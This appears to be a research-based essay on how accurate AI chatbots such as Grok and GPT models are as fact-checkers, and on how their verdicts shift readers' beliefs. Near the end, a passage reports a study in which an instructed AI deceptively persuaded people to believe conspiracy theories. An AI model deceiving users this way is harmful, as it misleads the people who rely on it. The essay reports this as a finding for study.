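The evidence that automation displaces human work is stronger for volunteers. X made Grok available in replies in early March 2025, and submissions of Community Notes fell substantially at about the same time. Renault and colleagues noticed the fall and suggested that people may use chatbots instead of notes, but said that their study did not establish the cause. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before the change to estimate what would have happened without it. They found that in the three months afterwards, the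 numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly below that estimate.

The coincidence is suggestive because someone who doubts a post can type a few words to Grok instead of spending 20 minutes researching a note that will probably never appear. If people are making that choice, Grok is reducing the supply of notes, which it uses as a source. It relied on a note 67 times in the airport case alone.

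But the programme had problems before Grok arrived. Indicator reported that the share of notes X displayed fell from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025. Volunteers had also begun to leave sooner before Grok's launch. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, compared with 40% of those who started in the second half, and both figures describe activity before the launch. For people who started in the first and second halves of 2024, the figures were 34% and 31%, so the decline continued at roughly the same pace.

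An estimate based on the previous three months can also mislead if those months were unusual. The period before Grok's launch included the aftermath of an American election and Trump's inauguration, when people had many political claims to dispute. If activity was going to fall once the news calmed down, the method would attribute part of that fall to Grok. It would also attribute to Grok the effects of any other change that X made in March 2025.

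It is also uncertain how far AI discourages the remaining volunteers. Mantzarlis and two co-authors had estimated that having a first note displayed made people 5% more likely to write another. In their updated analysis, with data up to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues describe any such effect as unclear. This weakens the argument that AI writers drive people away by taking the limited places for displayed notes.

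Many posts also have both a note and a chatbot answer. Among the 4,565 posts with a note in Wack and Warren's sample, the first note came before the first recorded request to Grok in 45.5% of cases, so in most of the others someone wrote a note after a user had already asked Grok. The sample covers only a tenth of matching requests, so the true first request was often earlier and the share of notes written after a request is probably higher. However, some of those notes may have come from X's AI writers, and the data can't include notes that people decided not to write.

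X could settle much of this by withholding Grok from a random group of users and counting the notes they write. Outsiders may be able to run a weaker test, because X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand. If non-subscribers wrote more notes during those hours than during equally busy hours without the limit, that would be much better evidence of displacement than the fall in March 2025.

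## How often machine verdicts are right

Whether Grok's arrival left X's users better or worse informed depends largely on how often its answers are right. To measure that, researchers need reliable verdicts to compare the answers with, but professional fact-checkers often disagree.

### Agreement among human checkers

An agreement rate is the share of claims on which two checkers, human or machine, give the same verdict. For their study of Grok, which has gone through several versions, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts from X as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that, in the September 2026 version, the three agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

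Low agreement among people limits the score that a machine can get. Suppose every fact-checker is right with probability *h*, makes mistakes independently of the others, and is equally likely to pick either wrong option. Two of them then agree with probability

*h*² + (1 − *h*)² ÷ 2.

If *h* is about 75%, this comes to 59.3%, which is how often a machine exactly as good as the fact-checkers would match a given fact-checker. Even a machine that was always right would match that fact-checker only 75% of the time.

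Real disagreements are less random than this. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged whether individual claims were factual, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.39. Alpha corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The experts therefore disagreed 61% as often as they would have if they had assigned the same labels at random. For example, if 80% of the labels were "true", random labelling would produce disagreement on 32% of claims, and the experts would disagree on about 20%.

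Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired. Some remained, so a strict expert would mark it false, but a lenient one might accept it. Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous, so some apparent machine errors are human mistakes or generous readings. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could not identify claims that the AI and the experts both got wrong.

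### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault and colleagues took their posts from 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks made to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI bot on X, between February and September 2025. That is at least 6,400 a day, more than six times the generous estimate of 1,000 checks a day for all the world's professional fact-checkers. The February 2026 version of the paper counted slightly more requests, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator reported that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

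On the 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, 1.4 percentage points less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Under the simple model above, Grok-3 would be right about 73% of the time and a fact-checker about 75%. With only 188 posts, the margin of error on Grok-3's agreement rate is about seven points, so Grok-3 could be somewhat better than the fact-checkers or clearly worse.

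The February version was less favourable to the bots. It used 100 posts, on which Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Between the two versions, Grok's shortfall against the fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but its agreement rate rose by only 3.4 points. The other 4.7 points of the change arose because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often on the larger set of posts. These figures all describe answers from 2025, and Grok now runs on newer models.

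In the February version, Grok did better when the researchers used its programming interface, where its agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with one another. Timing may explain part of the gap. The public bot typically replies in about a minute, often before anyone else has examined the post, while researchers can ask the model the same question months later, when a search may turn up a finished fact-check. The instructions may also matter, because a public reply has to fit into a conversation, while a researcher can restrict the model to one of three verdicts. The company might also run a cheaper or older model in public. To separate these causes, researchers would have to send the same question to the public bot and the programming interface at the same moment, with the same instructions.

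Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They disagreed less sharply on the remaining third.

Wack and Warren seem to have found much closer agreement in early 2026. Perplexity's model accepted 84.2% of the posts that Grok had called true and rejected 79.8% of those it had called false. These percentages exclude posts that Perplexity's model rated as mixed or could not resolve. Across all 600 of the Grok answers checked, a third of which were verdicts of mixed, the two models gave the same verdict on 294 (49%) and contradicted each other on 64 (11%). In both studies, the models seldom contradicted each other but often differed over whether a claim was clear enough to decide. Agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may have relied on the same mistaken page.

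Glauser reported that in an early version of Renault and colleagues' study, the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of those notes may not have contradicted the bots' verdicts. Wack and Warren used an LLM to classify 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and 37.4% of the notes did not dispute the post's central claim but, for instance, objected to its framing or added missing context. If the same share applied to Renault and colleagues' posts, the bots would have contradicted the notes outright on about 13% to 18% of the posts deemed misleading.

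### How a benchmark scores evidence and verdict

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers. AVeriTeC, a widely used benchmark, consists of real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators turned each fact-check into questions, answers and web sources, and labelled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, they recorded three answers that put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and labelled the claim refuted.

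A program that called every claim refuted would get this one right without looking anything up. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, gave credit only when a program's verdict was correct and its evidence was good enough:

AVeriTeC score = claims with a correct verdict and an evidence score above the threshold ÷ all claims.

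A program gets credit for the Kenyan claim if it finds figures near 10% and answers "refuted". It gets no credit if it bases that answer on an unrelated page about Kenyan wildlife, or if it finds the right figures but answers "supported".

Scoring software compares the evidence a program found with the evidence the annotators recorded. The official method, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) also follows, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose item A has a similarity of 0.9 to the first reference answer and 0.8 to the second, while item B has 0.7 and 0.1. Pairing A with the first answer and B with the second totals 1.0, so the algorithm chooses the opposite pairing, which totals 1.5. A program that proves the point with a source the annotators never used may get a low evidence score.

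Twenty-one teams entered the 2024 competition, and the winner scored 63%. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of score to claims that combine text and pictures. The best of the six systems in the final phase scored 0.5455, meaning it got both the verdict and the evidence right for about 55% of the claims. The two competitions used different claims, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that claims with pictures are harder to check.

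A high score can also be less impressive when most of the claims are false. About three in five AVeriTeC claims are refuted. In one early experiment by a Czech team, a small model that searched archived web pages got 50 of 100 claims right, while a program that always answered "refuted" would have got 66.

Political claims that PolitiFact has rated should be easier, because many of its verdicts are on the web and may also be in a model's training text. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 such claims, and concluded that the models needed selected evidence to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web. The models had to choose among six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford, *AI Chatbots Struggle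 at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*), so many small differences of judgement counted as errors, such as calling a "Mostly True" claim "True". The companies have since released newer models.

### More roles, more votes or a larger model

A company that wants better verdicts can use more computing power on each claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this: using a larger model, asking the same model several times, and dividing the work among several roles. To keep searching from affecting the comparison, the study gave every procedure the same packet of passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. A packet usually held eight passages, some from the annotators' evidence and some about other claims.

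The study used four models that anyone can download. Two were versions of Qwen 3.5, one with about 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with about 27 billion. The others were Gemma 4, with 31 billion, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with about 30 billion.

For the vote, the small Qwen model judged each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority decided. The researchers call the procedure with several roles a Tribunal. It works in four steps:

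1. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim and back them with quotations.
2. A program checks that the quotations appear in the passages.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing what the other role said it showed.
4. A program accepts a finding only if the auditor read it the same way, then derives the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepts none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as an answer of "not enough information".

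| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Claims decided | Decided claims that were right | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, one answer | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 27B, one answer | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 31B, one answer | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 30B, one answer | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Qwen 9B, Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
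| Qwen 27B, Tribunal | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |

"Decided" means the procedure gave any verdict other than "not enough information". Tokens are the pieces of text that the models read and wrote.

The larger Qwen model got 30 fewer claims right than the smaller one, mainly because it answered "not enough information" much more often. One claim said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information". The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed them better. The benchmark counted its stricter reading as an error, though the human experts had also disagreed about how strict to be.

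Voting got ten more claims right than a single answer, at five times the cost. That gain is small, given that the vote and the single answer differed in correctness on 8% of claims when only the order of the passages had changed. The Tribunal by itself did worse than a single answer from the same model because it abstained on 132 claims. It was more useful as a second opinion. When the researchers replaced the small model's verdict with the Tribunal's wherever the Tribunal had reached one, the combination got 195 claims right, about as many as the vote for a similar cost. But the Tribunal also overturned seven of the model's correct verdicts.

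Some abstentions came from a badly designed rule. On the Kenyan tourism claim, three of the models working alone correctly answered "refuted". In the larger model's Tribunal, both proposing roles and the auditor agreed, but the program rejected their finding because a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. The researchers tried six versions of the Tribunal, and all six abstained on this claim.

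Checking a verdict with another company's model may also be less reassuring than people expect. The large Qwen model and Gemma, which come from different companies, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

These results show that a larger model isn't automatically the safer choice, and that a model's score can depend more on how readily it gives a definite verdict than on how well it interprets the text. The tests can't establish whether larger models are generally worse at checking facts, because the researchers ran compressed versions of all four models with their reasoning mode switched off, and had developed the instructions using the smallest one.

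### Losing evidence during the search

Outside an experiment, a program has to find its own evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the same team gave a small model 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based benchmarks (FEVER and FEVER 2.0), and traced the evidence from search to verdict.

The team first made searching easy by giving the program small collections built from the annotators' evidence. One search then found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The program still wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims with a clear answer, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model gave that answer, and in the other 18 an automatic rule replaced the model's verdict with it.

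One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and wrote that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rule changed the answer to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only that answer would probably have blamed the search for the error.

The team then replaced the small collections with about 20 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, full archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy on AVeriTeC had been 65.0%, so it must have dropped to between 36% and 48%. More elaborate search procedures, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not recover the loss. Commercial assistants with larger models and better search engines may lose less, but they search the whole web, where the evidence may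 be missing or false.

### Which kinds of claim machines get wrong

Models' accuracy varies across the four AVeriTeC labels. The table shows, for three of the models, how many claims with each label they got right in the fixed-evidence experiment.

| Reference label | Claims | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 105 | 72 (69%) | 44 (42%) | 44 (42%) |
| Refuted | 105 | 74 (70%) | 73 (70%) | 76 (72%) |
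| Not enough evidence | 45 | 33 (73%) | 38 (84%) | 36 (80%) |
| Conflicting evidence | 45 | 7 (16%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

The two larger models did much worse on supported claims than on refuted ones. A test based on fact-checkers' archives would barely reveal this weakness, because professionals rarely publish a verdict of "true". Only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts in a collection that Wack and Warren analysed were plain confirmations. But X's users often ask about accurate posts. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true.

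The gap between the models' scores therefore depends on the mix of claims. Based on the success rates in the table, if 8% of claims are true and the rest false, the small Qwen model would score about 70% and the large one about 67%. If half are true, the small model would still score about 70%, but the large one would drop to 56%.

Conflicting evidence is the hardest category. In AVeriTeC's second competition, held in 2025, no system scored above 0.1 on it or on claims with too little evidence. The models in the table did far better on claims with too little evidence, partly because they often applied that label to other claims too. To identify conflicting evidence, a model must detect that two good sources disagree and that neither settles the matter. Such conflicts are common in the disputes that people most want checked.

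Accuracy also depends on how old a claim is. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when NPR and NewsGuard asked about them. The chatbots also repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Many of these stories may already have been debunked online. The chatbot errors that Full Fact found on breaking stories came mostly before it had published its checks. No study has yet measured accuracy on the same large set of claims after an hour, a day and a month, which would show how quickly answers improve.

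Models can misjudge an image even when the event it shows is real. After a passenger nearly went out of a window on a Ryanair flight, Full Fact asked several models about an AI-generated image of the cabin window. Most wrongly said the image was real. A search would have confirmed the incident, but verifying the image required separate evidence.

There is much less evidence on languages other than English. Renault and colleagues counted only requests in English, and Wack and Warren used a collection of professional verdicts in English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that the main benchmarks provide clean and complete evidence. For a person asking in a smaller language, the evidence may be neither, because there are fewer local outlets to report on a claim and fewer fact-checks to correct it. Accuracy is therefore probably lower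 in other languages than in English, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### Declining to answer

A machine can avoid some errors by abstaining, which means giving no verdict. Coverage is the share of claims on which it gives a verdict. Suppose a chatbot gives verdicts on 1,000 claims, and researchers sort those claims into five equal groups by difficulty.

| Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
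| Easiest fifth | 190 | 10 |
| Second fifth | 180 | 20 |
| Third fifth | 160 | 40 |
| Fourth fifth | 140 | 60 |
| Hardest fifth | 80 | 120 |
| All claims | 750 | 250 |

If the chatbot answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy 75%. If it declines the hardest fifth, coverage falls to 80% and accuracy on the rest rises to about 84% (670 ÷ 800). It makes 120 fewer errors but also withholds 80 correct answers. In general, if overall accuracy is *a* and the chatbot declines a share *d* of claims, of which it would have got a share *x* right, its accuracy on the rest is

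(*a* − *d* × *x*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

This works only if the chatbot can identify which claims are hard. If it declines a fifth of claims at random, *x* equals *a* and accuracy stays at 75%. If it selects them somewhat better than at random and would have got 60% of the declined claims right, accuracy rises to about 79%.

The two Qwen models show the same trade-off. The large one decided 57 fewer claims than the small one, giving 35 fewer correct verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones. Deciding fewer claims would therefore be better only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That might be true of a claim about a medicine, but perhaps not of one about a celebrity's age.

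To test whether the models would abstain when they lacked relevant evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the experiment with the annotators' evidence removed, leaving only passages about other claims. The small Qwen model still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, the large one on 21, and the small model's Tribunal on 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted that passage as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed.

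Most of these unsupported decisions matched the reference label (27 of 43 for the small model and 17 of 21 for the large one). The models may have memorized the answers, or the other passages may have contained hints. Even when an answer was correct, a reader could not confirm it from the evidence provided.

Grok seldom abstained in public. It declined to judge 2.1% of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, and gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%. Perplexity's model, which was explicitly told to say when it could not determine an answer, failed to resolve 12% of the posts in their check. Some of those contained no factual claim, but the difference suggests that Grok may have judged some posts it should have declined to judge. Mixed verdicts are also a poor substitute for declining, because readers who took them as a warning may have doubted many true posts. Perplexity's model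 found 100 accurate out of the 167 mixed-rated posts it could resolve.

### A test on fresh claims

None of these accuracy figures comes from the leading commercial models of autumn 2026. Most come from models their developers have since replaced, and the November experiments used small or medium-sized models that anyone can run.

The closest available figures for the newest models measure how faithfully they summarise a supplied document, a simpler task than fact-checking. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test in which the latest systems from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in late October 2026. These rates measure how often a model adds claims that the document does not support. They suggest that even the latest models can misreport a source, but they aren't error rates for fact-checking, because an unsupported claim may not change the verdict and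 an agent that checks its own quotations might catch it.

A convincing test would start with a random sample of the posts that people ask about, in several languages and including pictures and video. Fact-checkers' archives are unsuitable because they contain few true claims. Researchers would put each question to the models within minutes of the first request, repeat it several times to see whether the answers change, and record the models' versions. They would store the verdicts before any professional check or Community Note appeared, so that no model could copy one.

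At least five professional fact-checkers would then investigate each post independently, without seeing the machines' answers. They would also mark whether they disagreed about the facts or only about how strictly to judge the wording. With about 1,040 posts, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 58% would be three percentage points. If five fact-checkers each spent half an hour on every post, the work would take 2,600 hours, or about a year and a half for one full-time person. Difficult posts would take longer, but a large AI company could easily pay for the work.

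Fresh claims are also hard to score because the evidence may not exist yet when someone asks a chatbot about them. The fact-checkers would therefore have to give two verdicts on each post, one based only on what anyone could have found at the time and one on everything known a month later. A chatbot that answered "too early to tell" about a video from an airport would get credit under the first verdict, even if the video later turned out to be fake.

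## What people believe after reading a machine's fact-check

A correct verdict does little good if readers don't believe it, and a wrong one does little harm if they see through it. Accuracy rates can't show how readers respond, so researchers also run experiments on them. Some of these measure discernment, the difference between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones:

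discernment = share of true claims believed − share of false claims believed.

Suppose people believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, and researchers try three ways to improve on that.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| General warning about fake news | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Accurate labels on false headlines | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
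| Accurate labels on true headlines | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The general warning lowers belief in both false and true headlines by ten points. People become harder to convince but no better at telling true from false. If a study measured only belief in false headlines, the warning would appear as effective as the accurate labels, and confirming true headlines would appear to have no benefit.

### ChatGPT's answers on 40 headlines

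DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024). The researchers chose 40 real headlines about American politics, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. They told ChatGPT that they had seen each claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true.

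The 2,159 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. About half said whether they would share each headline, and the other 1,049 said whether they believed it. The table shows the results for belief, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | People | Discernment compared with no fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| No fact-check | 241 | – |
| ChatGPT's answer under every headline | 247 | −4.5 points (−10.0 to 0.9) |
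| ChatGPT's answer if they clicked a button | 261 | −0.3 points (−5.5 to 5.0) |
| Fact-check written by a person | 300 | +18.1 points (12.0 to 24.0) |

ChatGPT's answers did not detectably help readers, although it called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming three, calling four false and remaining unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, counted every "unsure" answer as wrong and put the model's accuracy at 52%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

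Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. These changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment ((4 × 12.75 + 2 × 9.12) ÷ 20 ≈ 3.5). Readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that a false headline was at least plausible.

The large gap between the human and machine fact-checks is weaker evidence than it looks. The human fact-checks plainly stated whether each headline was true or false, and nearly all of their benefit came from a 15.6-point rise in belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so the experiment can't show how readers would have responded if it had confirmed them all. The researchers also added the group shown human fact-checks in 2024, a year after the others, because the journal's reviewers asked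 for it.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't. The gap was 29 points even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. The answers didn't necessarily increase belief, because people may have clicked mainly on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the answer.

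### Repeating the test with live search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1, with web search. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline and then rated the headline again. The researchers made a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot by changing the model's instructions and the news sites it could search. In the first study 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second 293 people chose one. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and on whether the headlines were true.

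| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Readers followed the chatbot in both directions. A wrong verdict on a true headline moved trust about as far as a right one. The chatbots helped overall because they were usually right. If *p* is the share of headlines that a chatbot gets right, the first study's figures imply that the gap in trust between true and false headlines changes by

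*p* × (0.93 + 0.78) − (1 − *p*) × (0.96 + 0.45) = 3.12*p* − 1.41.

At 90% accuracy the gap widens by 1.4 points on the five-point scale. At 52%, the figure for ChatGPT 3.5, it widens by only 0.2 points, which is broadly consistent with the null result three years earlier. Below about 45% the chatbot would do more harm than good. The formula leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and assumes that people would trust a poor chatbot as readily as a good one. They might not, once they had noticed a few of its mistakes.

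"Unverifiable" verdicts had no consistent effect on trust in true headlines. Trust fell by 0.63 points in the first study and rose by 0.19 in the second. Trust in false headlines fell in both studies, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty in 2023 had increased belief in them. Readers can evidently react differently when a chatbot declines to judge a claim, perhaps depending on how it words the answer.

He and colleagues suggest that their results were better than those from 2023 because their chatbot had web search and instructions for fact-checking, the headlines were all recent, and people could ask the chatbot questions instead of reading a screenshot. They didn't test these explanations separately. Their study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a fact-check in between, so some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

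### Explanations that persuade even when they are wrong

A chatbot can give reasons for its verdict, which should help readers catch its mistakes. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and 80 online participants. Each participant judged 20 claims from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16 and gave each group a different kind of help.

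GPT-3.5's explanations reached the right answer on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often each group was right on those claims and on the rest.

| Help given | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

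People who read the model's explanation judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who had no help. They took about one minute per claim, while those who read the passages took two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and would have scored slightly higher overall by always copying the model's answer.

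When readers did spot a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes, then gave details that supported the claim. A more fluent model would probably contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors could be harder for readers to notice.

Showing people arguments for both sides protected them from GPT-3.5's errors but made its correct answers less useful, because the model could also argue well for the wrong side. For example, it supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers by simply asserting it, when he ranked fifth. Based on the table, a single explanation beats arguments for both sides once the model is right more than 60% of the time, and beats Wikipedia passages above about 70%. These thresholds are rough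 because each group had only 16 people, but they suggest that the case for giving a single answer gets stronger as models improve, even though each remaining error can still mislead people.

Later studies support parts of this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people moved less towards an LLM's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to detect errors. As before, showing people the LLM's arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when its own guess was wrong. The paper found no evidence that people working with the LLM were more accurate than the LLM alone.

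*CANDY* (2025) tested people on Chinese misinformation. Those working alone got between 58.3% and 73.0% of claims right, depending on their education, while those with an LLM got between 74.3% and 85.0%. Adding web search to the LLM raised scores a little further. Like the 74% in the earlier study, these figures are averages, so people may still have been less accurate with the LLM on some claims.

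### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The largest lasting changes in belief come from experiments in which people discuss a conspiracy theory with an LLM. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. An LLM summarised the belief in a sentence, and each person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds responding to the evidence given by each person in the treatment group, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

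Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later and appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker examined claims the AI had made and rated 99.2% of them true and 0.8% misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The AI was arguing about subjects that people have investigated for decades, such as the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination.

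The researchers have since corrected the paper. They had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data, according to a news release by Phelan for the publisher of Science, the journal that published the paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reported that the reanalysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The corrected record, from September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses and keeps the 20% figure.

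The same researchers ran two more experiments to find out why the conversations work. In the first, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they repeated the conversation with GPT-4 and removed one feature at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, halving the length of its replies, and presenting the conversation as a debate each made no detectable difference.

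These comparisons could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter a little. The version without evidence also differed in several ways at once. The AI made fewer specific claims and cited fewer sources, but also told more stories and appealed more to feelings.

In the second experiment, conversations with GPT-5.2 lowered people's belief in their theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else. Of the people who began by thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking the opposite. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, which matters for social media, where a chatbot may get only one reply. But the message responded to reasons the person had just written out, and someone who asks "is this true?" usually hasn't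 given any.

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but in data pooled from three experiments, the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. The participants had volunteered for online studies, so they may not have included the most committed believers.

Like other breaking news, new conspiracy theories give an AI little evidence to work with. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 people within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people in the week after Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, was assassinated in September 2025. In both cases, conversations with the AI lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat. They also lowered belief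 more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the first case and 6.5 in the second.

In the Trump experiment, the AI more often stressed how much was still unknown and told people to consult reliable sources. So it may be possible to reduce belief in a rumour without being able to disprove it. The lasting effects were less clear. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect secrecy around a second one. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan, though they slightly reduced general conspiracy beliefs.

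In all of these experiments, the AI was instructed to argue against conspiracy theories, but AI can also persuade people to believe them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), He and colleagues asked participants to name a theory they were unsure about, then had them talk with an AI that argued either for it or against it. They report that the AI was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Participants who had talked with a deceptive AI then had a second conversation that corrected its false claims, which users misled by a chatbot's mistakes usually don't get.

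### Naming Grok

Besides counting requests on X, Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading LLM fact-checks made participants' beliefs meaningfully more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. In one such study, described by Glauser, warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% among more than 14,000 participants. Because the studies tested different claims on different participants, comparing them can't establish that machines and professionals are equally persuasive.

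When researchers told people that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Users on X always know when they are reading Grok's answer, so the test that named Grok is closer to what happens there. An answer that persuades people in an anonymous test may be less persuasive on X to people who dislike Grok, even if its evidence is good.

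This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results, since their deliberately slanted chatbots changed trust among both liberals and conservatives. The political distance between reader and chatbot mattered mainly for true headlines that were also far from the reader's politics. But those chatbots had no reputation, while people may already have opinions about Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. Readers' choice of chatbot may divide them more than the chatbots' persuasion does. When participants could pick a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

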